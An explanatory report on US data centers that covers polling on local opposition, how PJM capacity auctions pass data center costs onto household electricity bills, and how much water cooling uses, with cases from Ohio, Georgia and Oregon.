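Global Strategy Group conducted a second survey for Climate Power in April. *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) reports that when the question did not specify an energy source, opponents of a local data center outnumbered supporters by 9 points. When the data center would use clean energy instead of fossil fuels, supporters led by 31 points. A smaller majority supported the clean version among rural voters in counties that had seen disputes over data centers. Promises of clean power may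 therefore be less persuasive in the places where developers need them most.

Both surveys favored the sponsor's cause. Blue Rose says it used randomization for the matchups but doesn't say it did so for the energy questions. Respondents who heard about coal and wind one after the other would have had an obvious cue to prefer wind.

Costs can push opinion the other way. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports on a January survey of 2,093 adults by Politico and Public First. Support for a local data center halved if it would add $10 a month to energy bills. At $25, 39% of the people who had been open to a project still supported it, and 48% were opposed. At $50, opposition reached almost 60%. These answers show how a developer could lose supporters, but not whether a promise of stable bills would win over opponents.

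Winning over opponents may be much more expensive. In June, the University of Virginia institute asked people who opposed a local data center or had no opinion how large a one-time tax rebate for every resident would have to be for them to say they supported it. The median answer was $10,000, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). The $10 monthly increase that halved support in Politico's poll would take more than 80 years to add up to that amount.

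Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. It would persuade only half of the people who weren't already supporters, but that would raise support from under one-fifth to nearly three-fifths. Another 22% said they would need more than $1 million, which was perhaps a way of refusing. The respondents weren't responding to a real offer and had no reason to name a low price, so $10,000 is probably more than they would actually take.

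Support for a project can depend on who is promoting it as well as on its terms. In Politico's January poll, 49% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 supported a plan to build more data centers in the United States, but only 28% supported a push by Trump to develop AI models by building more data centers. Among voters undecided about the midterms, support fell from 36% to 15%. The second question added both Trump and AI, so the poll cannot separate their effects. Because mentioning AI made so little difference in Change Research's test, Trump's name probably accounts for most of the drop. It may also explain why the requirement that companies build their own power supply did so poorly in the Rainey Center's survey, which introduced it as Trump's pledge.

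### Fabrizio's conditions

In a September 14 memo, Trump's longtime pollster Tony Fabrizio advised Republican candidates to talk about the conditions for building data centers (Isenstadt, 2026, *Trump pollster gives GOP a data center survival guide*). His polling found that registered voters opposed building more data centers by 65% to 24% if no conditions were attached. But 61% favored allowing construction with conditions, compared with 28% who would prohibit data centers altogether.

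The memo calls unqualified support "a losing position" and warns candidates that the words "I support building more data centers" would end up in an opponent's advertisement. It offers a script in three steps:

1. Validate voters' concerns about utility bills, the power grid and water.
2. Draw the line by vowing not to support projects that make families subsidize them or let technology companies harm the surrounding community.
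3. Argue that projects should go ahead only if the companies provide their own power, protect ratepayers and safeguard local water.

Fabrizio thought the order mattered because it makes voters' concerns the standard for approving a project, instead of asking voters to set them aside. He also advised candidates to insist that the conditions be enforceable, and not to lead with jobs or China, dismiss local concerns, or defend a project before its costs and demands on resources are known. This advice partly corrected the NRSC, whose recommended message in August had ended with China winning the AI race. On the day Fabrizio sent the memo, Trump contradicted its advice, saying, "it's all a hoax. The data centers are great."

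Support was 24% without conditions and 61% with them, but the 37-point difference cannot be attributed to the conditions alone, because the second question also changed the alternative. People who wanted no conditions had to choose between conditions and a ban, and most of them presumably chose conditions. If voters answered consistently, about 37% oppose unconditional building but would not ban data centers. These voters are the natural audience for the script, but the figures do not show that they would accept a data center near home or believe a candidate who recited the three steps.

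The 28% support for prohibition also depends on the other options respondents were given. In the August poll by Public First and the technology foundation, supporters of a permanent statewide ban outnumbered opponents by 20 points, according to Route Fifty. It also found overwhelming support for making data centers pay their full electricity costs and for giving residents a binding vote. Many people evidently support both strict conditions and a ban, but choose conditions when they can choose only one.

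In a July poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates AI regulation, 57% of 2,202 registered voters similarly chose "clear rules" when a moratorium was among the alternatives (*Data Center National Polling*, 2026). The rules combined transparency, community input and protection against higher bills, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

### Arguments compared with terms

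Net support, the share in favor minus the share opposed, allows a rough comparison of several of these results. Leaving out AI raised it by 6 points in Change Research's national question. Specifying clean energy raised it by 40 points in Climate Power's April survey, and Fabrizio's conditions raised it by 74. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulating AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about a local data center with and without AI safety rules. Without the rules, 57% would keep it out and 21% would allow it. With them, 47% would allow it and 38% would not, a 45-point improvement in net support (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026).

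Better terms therefore appear to change people's answers much more than better arguments do. How much more is uncertain, because the largest shifts were reported by sponsors with a stake in the results, who compared answers to different questions. The German experiment, which did use random assignment, supports the conclusion but doesn't show how large the difference is in the United States.

Survey respondents can take it as given that a data center will run on clean power or won't raise bills, but residents at a public meeting have to decide whether to believe the developer. In Escalent's survey, 15% rated data center companies as credible sources about data centers, half the share for independent energy experts. Climate Power found that the share of people who distrusted AI companies to look out for them was 27 points higher than the share who trusted them. At the launch of the August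 poll, Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, an industry trade group, asked what it would take for people to believe that the companies would keep their promises.

Several large developers signed Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March, promising to cover the full cost of the new power generation they need. Only 9% of voters in the Rainey Center's survey had heard about the signing. When told that the pledge was voluntary, 15% considered it sufficient and 61% wanted Congress to make it binding. Developers need legislators or regulators to make such promises enforceable.

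A single question also can't reproduce a campaign, in which people hear both sides many times. In January, many people still seemed open to persuasion. Plautz and Marshall report that 36% of Politico's respondents neither supported nor opposed a data center within three miles, and only 21% were very confident in their answers to questions about data centers. Technology companies were already advertising the jobs and economic benefits. By October, opposition in the same poll had risen from 28% to 50%.

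## What data centers do to electricity bills

In March, 43% of Americans whose home energy costs had risen told Pew that data centers were a major reason. Whether they were right depends on where they live and which years they had in mind. A household's bill pays for electricity, power plants kept ready for the hours of highest demand, regional high-voltage lines, and local wires. A new data center can raise all four costs, but it also helps pay them.

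### How the costs reach a household

Energy is the largest part of the wholesale price of power. A regional grid operator runs the cheapest power plants first and adds more expensive ones as demand rises. The most expensive plant it needs in a given hour sets the price for all of them. A data center draws power day and night, so the operator sometimes has to run a more expensive plant than it otherwise would. That plant may cost hardly any more than the others on a mild spring night, but several times as much in a cold snap, and everyone who buys power in that hour pays the higher price.

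The grid also needs enough power plants for the few hours a year when demand peaks, including some that seldom run. Plant owners receive a capacity price for promising to be available at those times, and electricity suppliers pass the cost on to customers. A data center can raise the capacity price before it opens, because the grid operator buys capacity in advance using a forecast of demand.

Customers have also helped pay for the transmission lines and substations that data centers need. The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel cites an estimate that transmission upgrades cost US consumers about $4 billion in 2024.

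Extra sales can also lower bills, because they spread a utility's fixed costs over more electricity. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so it has to collect $100 per megawatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2 million. If serving it costs the utility an extra $100 million a year, the network cost per megawatt-hour falls to about $92. If serving it costs an extra $300 million, the network cost rises to about $108. Other customers pay less as long as the extra cost stays below $200 million and the data center pays the same rate as everyone else. They can still end up paying more if the data center negotiates a discount, or if it closes early and leaves the utility with lines that nobody uses.

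### The jump in capacity prices

PJM operates the grid and wholesale electricity market for Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, including Ohio. It buys most of its capacity in auctions, each covering a "delivery year" that runs from June to May. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and takes the cheapest offers from power plants and from customers who promise to cut their use when asked. Everyone whose offer it accepts gets the same price, so a shortage of a few thousand megawatts can raise the price of all the capacity it buys.

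PJM prices capacity in dollars per megawatt per day. At a price of $300, a household that adds 2.5 kilowatts (0.0025 megawatts) to peak demand pays about $22.50 a month (0.0025 × $300 × 30 days). PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows how much this cost has changed.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Capacity bought × price | Monthly cost to the household |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
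| 2018/19 | $164.77 | $10.9 billion | $12.36 |
| 2019/20 | $100.00 | $7.0 billion | $7.50 |
| 2020/21 | $76.53 | $7.0 billion | $5.74 |
| 2021/22 | $140.00 | $9.3 billion | $10.50 |
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | $3.9 billion | $3.75 |
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion | $2.56 |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | $2.17 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $20.24 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $24.69 |
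| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $25.01 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $24.38 |

*PJM capacity auction results, with the approximate cost to a household that adds 2.5 kilowatts to peak demand*

The price rose ninefold in the July 2024 auction, and the increase reached bills in June 2025. That month, the supply part of many Ohio consumers' bills rose by 10% to 35%, according to the Consumers' Counsel. FirstEnergy, which owns several Ohio utilities, told federal regulators that its customers' total bills would rise by 11% to 20%, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. The household in the example would have paid $18 more a month, an increase of 12% to 15% on a bill of $120 to $150.

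The next auction added much less. PJM expected it to raise some customers' bills by 1.5% to 5%, according to Energy Central (2025). The jump also looks larger than it would over a longer period because it starts from the $28.92 paid for 2024/25, the lowest price in the table. The newest price is about twice that of 2018/19.

A temporary cap held down the price in the last three auctions. When PJM reran the newest one without the cap, the price rose to $554.72 in most of the region, which would cost the household about $42 a month. The total cost would have been $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. Even at the capped price, PJM ended up 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement. The shortfall would leave PJM with thinner reserves and more risk, though it wouldn't necessarily cause blackouts.

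High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, but so far they have attracted few. New plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied only 525 megawatts in the latest auction. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues at New Jersey's utility regulator blame slow permitting, difficulty in finding sites and a shortage of equipment. Investors are also wary, because an auction guarantees a price for only one year, PJM keeps reconsidering its rules, and nobody knows how many data centers will be built. PJM notes that the cap can also reduce investment, so the cap saves households money now but could prolong the shortage.

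### The market monitor's estimate

Monitoring Analytics, an independent company, watches PJM's markets for flaws and abuses. To estimate the effect of data centers, it calculates what each auction would have cost if PJM's demand forecast had not included them, and compares that with the actual cost. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the newest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, or 38.2%. For the last four auctions together, it attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46.2% of the total.

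Households had paid little of that by the November 2026 election. The two latest auctions account for $12.8 billion of it and will affect bills only from June 2027. Bills during the campaign reflected the capacity price set in the 2026/27 auction.

Much of the cost also comes from data centers that didn't exist when PJM held the auctions. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, about $6.2 billion of it to ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports the same finding in percentages. Speculative forecasts raised capacity prices by 61%, which is 38% of the new total, and existing and committed data centers raised them by 4%. Across three auctions, forecast data centers accounted for $21.3 billion of the roughly $47 billion cost of capacity, but in its headline the association attributes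 the full $47 billion, spread over three years, to forecasts of unbuilt data centers.

Data center demand in PJM's forecasts grew from 7,927 megawatts for 2025/26 to 21,470 for 2028/29. It grew by about 4,400 megawatts between the last two auctions, more than eight times what new plants and upgrades supplied in the more recent one.

One of several objections to the monitor's estimate is that it attributes to data centers a shortage that also has other causes. When supply is tight, removing any 21,000 megawatts of demand would lower the price, whether it came from data centers or from air conditioners. Lahvis and colleagues attribute the high prices to obstacles to new supply as well as to demand. But the air conditioners were already there when capacity cost $28.92, and Lahvis and colleagues also call data centers the primary driver of the current risk of shortages.

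PJM's rules also contributed. For 2025/26, it changed how it rates each plant's contribution to reliability. The plants and other resources offered in that auction had 11% more nameplate capacity than those in the previous one, partly because a large Virginia utility's area had joined, but PJM credited them with 9% less capacity. PJM attributes part of that drop to the new method. The monitor's comparison removes the data centers but keeps each auction's rules, so it cannot show what the same data centers would have cost under the old rules.

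Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, mainly blame PJM's auction design. They spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimate that errors in it cost residents $12 billion from 2025 to 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on data centers and energy, so it has an interest in the subject, as does PJM. Their estimate and the monitor's could both be correct. If PJM buys too much capacity in a tight market, correcting the error and removing the data centers would each lower the price, and the two savings would overlap.

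Data centers would pay some of the $6.3 billion themselves, because they pay for capacity like other customers. They make up roughly an eighth of forecast peak demand, so if all of them open, they should pay about $2 billion of the $16.4 billion auction total. Other customers would then pay about $4 billion of the increase, or more if many of the data centers never open. PJM also points out that the auction total differs from what customers pay overall, since some suppliers own plants or signed contracts at other prices.

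The estimate is too low in other respects, because the price cap kept prices from reflecting the full effect of rising demand and the monitor counted only capacity costs. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers have also raised the cost of energy and transmission for the people and businesses that pay regulated utility rates.

### Does an Ohio family pay $70 a month?

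Innovation Ohio's *Toolkit*, a progressive advocacy group's guide to campaigning against data centers, says they will cost an average Ohio family $70 more a month by 2028. It credits the figure, dated September 2025, to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

The newest auction covers the year that begins in June 2028. At its price of $325, the household with 2.5 kilowatts of peak demand will pay $24.38 a month for capacity. If data centers account for 38% of that, as the monitor estimates, their share is about $9. For capacity alone to cost this household $70 a month, the price would have to reach $933, or the household would have to draw more than 7 kilowatts at the peak at the $325 price.

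The claim is more plausible without the price cap, which PJM extended to the 2028/29 auction after the environmental group made its estimate. But even at the uncapped price, a household would pay only $42 for all its capacity, including what it would have needed without any data centers. At the highest uncapped price in PJM's simulation, $776.69 in northern Illinois, it would pay $58.

Energy and transmission costs could add to the total. According to the monitor, wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, and would have cost $103.40 without the effect of data centers on capacity prices. A household that uses one megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours) a month therefore paid about $11 a month for that effect. Wholesale power had risen by $38 per megawatt-hour in a year from all causes, so to reach $70, data centers would have to cost the household nearly twice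 as much as the entire increase.

Innovation Ohio also says "electricity costs surged tenfold in one year". The capacity price rose almost that much, but capacity is a small part of the bill. For the household in the example, the capacity charge rose from about $2 a month to $20.

Brown's advertisements had a sounder basis than the toolkit's numbers. Ohio's large utilities are all in PJM, where data centers were probably adding around $11 a month to a typical household's bill when the campaign began, not counting any effect on energy prices. This weakens the NRSC's view that the problem was one of perception. Better information might persuade someone who believes the $70 figure that the increase is smaller, but it would also confirm that data centers raise bills.

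### What else raised bills

The monitor's comparison of the first halves of 2025 and 2026 shows how much of the increase came from other parts of the wholesale price.

| Part of the wholesale price | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | $23.47 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | $13.22 |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | $1.06 |
| Other | $1.73 | $2.32 | $0.59 |
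| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 | $38.34 |

*Wholesale cost of power in PJM per megawatt-hour; parts may not add up exactly because of rounding*

Energy accounted for 61% of the increase and capacity for 34%. The measured effect of data centers, $11.11 per megawatt-hour, explains at most 29% of the increase, and slightly less after subtracting the effect they already had in June 2025. The $11.11 is nearly 11% of the $103.40 price without data centers. The monitor's slides call it a 9.7% increase, but that is its share of the final price.

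Much of the increase came in January 2026, when energy cost $155.39 per megawatt-hour, more than three times its cost in any month from March to June. January accounted for a fifth of the half-year's electricity but 42% of its energy cost. From February to June, energy averaged about $52, close to its average for the first half of 2025. A brief midwinter spike suggests cold weather and expensive fuel more than data centers, whose demand is fairly steady. Data centers could still have made the spike worse, because any additional demand is costly when the grid is short of power, but the monitor has not estimated by how much.

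By the end of July, data centers' share of the wholesale price had fallen to 9%, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour, according to Utility Dive (2026). The wholesale price over those seven months was 46% higher than a year earlier, although average demand had grown by only 2.2%.

Transmission costs rose by less than 6%, but the cost of lines now under construction will reach bills later, because utilities recover what they spend on a line over decades and generally start once it is in service. The wholesale figures also leave out the local network. Utilities raise local network charges to pay for replacing old equipment and repairing storm damage, whether or not there are data centers nearby.

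Average electricity bills in New Jersey were roughly 17% to 20% higher in 2025 than in 2024, for a similar mix of reasons. Lahvis and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to capacity prices.

### Where growth lowered rates

Data centers and other large customers have not raised prices everywhere. In 2025, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, reported that from 2019 to 2024, states where electricity use grew faster tended to have smaller price increases, or price decreases after inflation. They attributed this to utilities spreading their fixed costs over more sales, as in the example of the $1 billion network.

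The pattern doesn't prove that growth lowered anyone's bill. Companies that need a lot of electricity look for places where it is cheap and likely to stay cheap, so low prices may have caused some of the growth. New large customers can also lower a state's average price without lowering any household's bill. They usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households do, because they take power at high voltage and need little of the local network.

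This finding and the monitor's could both be right, because this one covers years before the jump in PJM's capacity price reached bills in June 2025. Until then, PJM had plenty of spare capacity, so a new data center could use existing plants. For each delivery year from 2019/20 to 2024/25, PJM bought enough capacity for reserves of 21% to 24%, against targets of no more than 18%. For 2028/29, the target is 20% but the auction secured only 14.4%, so additional demand now competes for plants that other customers need.

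How a state pays for power plants also affects bills. In much of the South and West, a utility owns its plants and a regulator sets rates to cover their average cost. Ohio and New Jersey instead rely on PJM's market, where the price of the last megawatt applies to every megawatt. Suppose a region has 100 equal plants that each need $50 to stay open, and growth requires one more that needs $300. Under average-cost rates, the cost per plant rises from $50 to about $52. In an auction with a single price, it rises to $300 for all 101. PJM customers benefited from this arrangement when capacity was plentiful and cost less than $30, but they now pay more because of it.

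A data center may therefore lower its neighbors' bills in a state with spare power plants and average-cost rates, while an identical one in Ohio raises them. Ohio households' bills would still rise if every new data center went to Virginia, because every part of PJM paid the same $325 in the newest auction.

### The AEP Ohio tariff

A large-load tariff sets special terms for a utility's biggest customers and is meant to keep other customers from paying their costs. AEP Ohio's version requires a new data center to pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, so one that reserves 500 megawatts and uses only 200 has to pay for 425. Without such a rule, the utility might build for 500 megawatts and recover most of the cost from its other customers. According to the Consumers' Counsel, the alternative that the large technology companies proposed would have shifted more costs onto households.

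The tariff seems to have discouraged speculative requests, since the list of projects seeking power from AEP Ohio shrank by more than half after the tariff took effect. That may also help customers across PJM if it makes demand forecasts more realistic. But in September 2026, critics cited in Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* still thought the demand predicted for Ohio relied on overambitious plans.

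A utility's tariff can make a data center pay for the substation built to serve it, but it has little effect on costs that arise elsewhere in the region. For example, it cannot refund what a household in Cleveland pays because the data center pushed up PJM's capacity price. Who should pay for upgrades to the wider network also remains in dispute. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets, issued an order about large customers in PJM. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order did not settle the question, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026).

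### Power of their own

The NRSC and Fabrizio both wanted companies to provide their own power. Whether that protects other customers depends on where the power comes from. If a company builds a new plant that is available whenever its data center needs it, the company adds as much supply as demand, and the capacity price should hardly change. If it instead signs a contract with an existing plant, it can still truthfully say that it pays for its own power, but other customers lose that plant and have to compete for the remaining supply.

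The market monitor recommended requiring new data centers to bring new generation. According to the American Public Power Association, it thought this would limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain forecasts on other customers, but not the effect of existing data centers. The main obstacle, which has also kept other investors from building, is the time it takes to get permits and turbines. A technology company can pay more for a gas turbine than most buyers, but it still has to wait. A data center that opens before its plant is ready has to draw power from the grid until then.

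In the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers' need for energy and infrastructure. Because the pledge is voluntary, a customer whose bill goes up cannot use it to claim a refund.

Bowring thinks the companies cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules even if they want to. A data center in PJM pays the auction price for its own capacity but does not compensate anyone else for the higher price they now pay. In the newest auction, paying for themselves would cost data centers about $2 billion, while the cost they impose on others is about twice that. Bowring would take data centers out of the main auction. They would contract for their own generation where they could, and PJM would buy the rest for them in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. Households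 would then pay a price that did not depend on how many data centers PJM expected. Bowring argues that the companies would also benefit by getting a reliable supply.

### The backstop and the December auction

PJM's approach is less complete. Principles backed by the White House and governors in the region called for a one-time purchase of new capacity to serve data centers, known as the backstop, before October 2026. Utilities with data centers would pay first, followed by utilities short of capacity, according to the consulting firm Charles River Associates. Households could still bear some of the costs, because these utilities serve them as well as data centers. PJM acknowledged that the plan would succeed only if states shielded retail customers from the costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

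FERC approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026). PJM had originally wanted to buy 6,800 megawatts, but by November utilities had lowered their forecasts so much that it might need only 630, according to analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

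PJM is due to buy capacity for 2029/30 on December 9, 2026, using the older, higher forecasts, so households may not benefit from the lower ones. The market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to wait until it had removed data centers from the forecast, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*. They said customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily. PJM and its board wanted to go ahead, pointing to the price cap and the disruption a delay would cause, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). Advocates from Maryland and four other states then appealed to FERC.

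The Maryland Office of People's Counsel had warned PJM about the forecast in August. The office's *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026) notes that Exelon, which owns several utilities in the region, had cut its estimate of "high probability" projects from 18 gigawatts to 11 since the end of 2025. The paper also cites the "worsening climate for local approvals of data centers" as a reason to expect less demand. If PJM takes that into account, residents who block data centers could lower the capacity price for everyone in the region.

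## What has been measured of water, land and noise

Opponents who answered Gallup's open question mentioned water as often as energy. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of 31 studies, reports that the number of English-language news stories mentioning data centers and water rose from about 8,000 in 2021 to more than 24,000 in 2025, with over 50,000 in the first half of 2026. Most of the water figures in those stories are estimates, because most data centers don't make their water meter readings public.

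### How cooling uses water

A cooling system carries the computers' heat outdoors. In many large data centers, air or liquid first absorbs the heat. A loop of chilled water then carries it to a refrigeration machine, and a second loop carries it to equipment on the roof or beside the building.

The outdoor equipment that cools a data center largely determines how much water it uses. In a cooling tower, warm water falls through moving air and part of it evaporates, which cools the rest. The operator has to replace the water that evaporates and regularly drain some of what remains, because minerals build up in it. A dry cooler blows outside air over a sealed coil, like a car radiator, so no water evaporates.

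The Rainey Center says many data centers reuse their cooling water for up to ten years. That can be true of the indoor loops, which take little water to fill. Masanet calculates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100 MW data center takes 468,000 to 1.5 million liters, about what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. But a building with sealed indoor loops may still have a cooling tower outside, and some outdoor equipment that companies call "closed-loop" also sprays water. Residents therefore can't tell how much water a project will use without knowing how it removes heat from the site.

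Cooling without evaporation usually takes more electricity. Dry coolers work poorly in hot weather, so refrigeration machines have to do more of the cooling. At a planned group of data centers in Louisiana, evaporative cooling will cut electricity demand during summer peaks by 25% to 35% compared with dry cooling, according to a company statement quoted in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026). PJM buys capacity to cover such peaks, so a data center there that saves a town's water may add to electricity bills across the region.

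Newer AI computers may ease this conflict because some can run on cooling liquid as warm as 45°C (113°F). Masanet estimates that a dry cooler could supply liquid at that temperature without refrigeration until the outside air reached about 40°C (104°F).

Water figures can measure withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source, or consumption, which is the part that doesn't come back, mostly because it evaporates. Data centers consume about 75% of what they withdraw, according to Han and colleagues, compared with about 12% for other customers of public water systems, who send most of their water down the drain to a treatment plant. Some estimates count only the water used on site, while others add the water that power plants use to generate a data center's electricity.

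### A 100-megawatt example

Engineers measure a data center's water use in liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by its computers. Computers that draw 100 MW use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, so at 1 liter per kilowatt-hour the site evaporates 2.4 million liters daily, or about 630,000 gallons.

| Liters per kilowatt-hour | Liters a day | Gallons a day | Homes that take in as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
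| 0.2 | 480,000 | 127,000 | 920 |
| 1.0 | 2.4 million | 634,000 | 4,600 |
| 2.5 | 6 million | 1.6 million | 11,500 |

*Water evaporated on site by 100 MW of computers, compared with average indoor use of 522 liters a day per home*

The top and bottom rows are close to the lowest and highest national averages that Masanet found in forecasts for 2030. The International Energy Agency estimates that a 100 MW data center directly consumes as much water as 2,600 households, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). That estimate falls between the first two rows.

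The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, told Ohio legislators in *Evaluating Data Center Policy* that comparisons with homes are "deeply flawed". The comparison in the last column of the table is flawed in a way that makes data centers look better, because homes return most of the water they take in, while the data center has evaporated all of the water shown. If homes return as much as other customers do on average, it would take about eight times as many homes as the table shows to consume the same amount.

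Power plants also consume water to supply data centers with electricity, an estimated 211 billion gallons in 2023 according to a widely used figure. Data centers used 176 terawatt-hours that year, so this works out to about 4.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, generating electricity for the computers in the example would consume nearly 11 million liters a day.

The water that power plants consume can cancel out savings on site. If an operator changes the cooling so that the site evaporates 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour instead of 1, but the new equipment raises the site's electricity use by about 18%, power plants will consume as much extra water as the site saves. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) points out that the extra water might also come from a different river basin. With wind or solar power, which need hardly any water, almost all of the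 saving would remain.

### National estimates

Discussions of data centers' water use usually start with the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). It estimated that data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, up from 5.6 billion in 2014. The laboratory's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), raises the forecast for electricity use to 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than three times the 2024 figure, but doesn't cover water.

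The 17 billion gallons of water that data centers consumed in 2023 is a small amount by national standards. The US Geological Survey estimated that farms and other irrigators withdrew 118 billion gallons a day in 2015. If data centers consume three-quarters of the water they withdraw, they withdrew less in all of 2023 than irrigators did in five hours at that rate.

Data centers' share of city water is larger, because public water systems supply about 97% of the water they use on site. Han and colleagues project that by 2030 data centers will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons a year and consume 60 to 110 billion. That would be 0.6% to 1.1% of all withdrawals by public water systems, but 4% to 7% of the water consumed by those systems' customers. Large improvements in efficiency could halve these figures.

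Forecasts of how much water data centers will use on site in 2030 vary widely. Masanet combined a low and a high electricity forecast from one research institute with the lowest and highest published rates of water use, and got a range from 66 billion liters (17 billion gallons, the same as in 2023) to 1.5 trillion liters (about 400 billion gallons). The two electricity forecasts differed by a factor of two, and the rates of water use per kilowatt-hour by a factor of 11. The most extreme electricity forecasts differ by a factor of about five, so using them would widen the range. The high figure is based on most data centers still cooling their computers with air and getting rid of the heat by evaporating water, and the low one on a substantial shift to advanced liquid cooling. AI companies are moving toward liquid cooling, so the highest figures are probably too high, but nobody knows how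 fast average water use per kilowatt-hour will fall.

### Inflated figures

Some published numbers are too large to be plausible. In September, Amir (2026), in *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water*, relayed a figure of 10.4 million acre-feet for data centers in seven states and compared it with the water use of all of California's cities. That is about 3.4 trillion gallons, or 15 times Berkeley Lab's national total for 2023, which includes water consumed by power plants. All US data centers together would have had to consume 67 liters for every kilowatt-hour they used in 2024 to reach that figure. Fuel-burning and nuclear power plants consume less than 5 liters per kilowatt-hour.

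Estimates of a data center's water use can depend on how much of the evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams they attribute to electricity. Masanet shows that attributing all of it gives 84 liters per kilowatt-hour in the United States. Subtracting the water that would have evaporated without the dam, and dividing the rest among the reservoir's uses, such as irrigation and flood control, gives 4.3 liters. The choice of method can therefore change the amount of water attributed to a data center's hydroelectric power about twentyfold.

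More careful sources also publish inconsistent figures. The Congressional Research Service repeats a water utilities' association's estimate that data centers account for about 2% of US water consumption, but also gives the figure of 17 billion gallons for 2023. Han and colleagues' percentages imply that customers of public water systems consume about 1,500 billion gallons a year. Seventeen billion is about 1% of that, and a much smaller share of a national total that includes farms.

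The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation considers the problem manageable and the alarm over it excessive. Its *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) opposes federal mandates on water, but recommends that states review large projects' effects on local water and require every facility to disclose how much it uses.

### The hottest day of the year

Even an accurate annual total can hide a shortage, because a water utility has to build pipes, pumps and treatment plants for the day of highest demand. Data centers with evaporative cooling need the most water on hot days, when residents are also watering their lawns. Han and colleagues found that a data center's use on its peak day is often six times its average, and sometimes more than ten times. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives figures for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin of 23,000 gallons on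 an average day and 700,000 at the peak, about 30 times as much.

Han and colleagues estimate that data centers will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030 if they keep using water at the 2024 rate. New York City supplies about 1,000 million gallons on an average day. With steady gains in efficiency, data centers would need 227 to 604 million. Han and colleagues based these projections on peak figures from government and utility records because operators rarely publish their own.

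The new water capacity would cost on the order of $10 billion nationally, which is small compared with the industry's spending on buildings. Time is often a bigger obstacle than money. Indiana is enlarging the supply for a development district where one company needs 8 million gallons a day for its data center. The work will cost more than $1 billion and take about six years, so the data center may not run at full capacity until 2031. Many states require large users to pay their share of such work, but the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) warns that households can end up paying for it. It also reports that two-thirds of data center construction since 2022 has been in areas already under high water stress.

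### Two Georgia counties and an Oregon town

In Newton County, Georgia, east of Atlanta, the developer of a new data center asked for 6 million gallons of water a day. That is less than one five-thousandth of what US public water systems withdraw, but it could have used up the county's surplus. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the county's water authority said, as Han and colleagues report.

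The Dalles, a drought-prone town in Oregon, has already committed much of its water supply. Google's data centers there consumed about 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40% of the city's water consumption, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Thirst for Data*. Google's consumption there equaled about 3% of Berkeley Lab's estimate for all US data centers two years earlier. Residents had only recently gained access to the figures, which shocked them.

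Fayette County, also near Atlanta, had a bigger scandal over much less water. Residents of the Annelise Park subdivision complained of low water pressure in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the county utility investigated and found two industrial-scale connections to a campus that the developer QTS was building. *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* (Skibell, 2026) reported that QTS had used nearly 30 million gallons without at first paying for them. Georgia was in a drought, and officials had told residents to stop watering their lawns.

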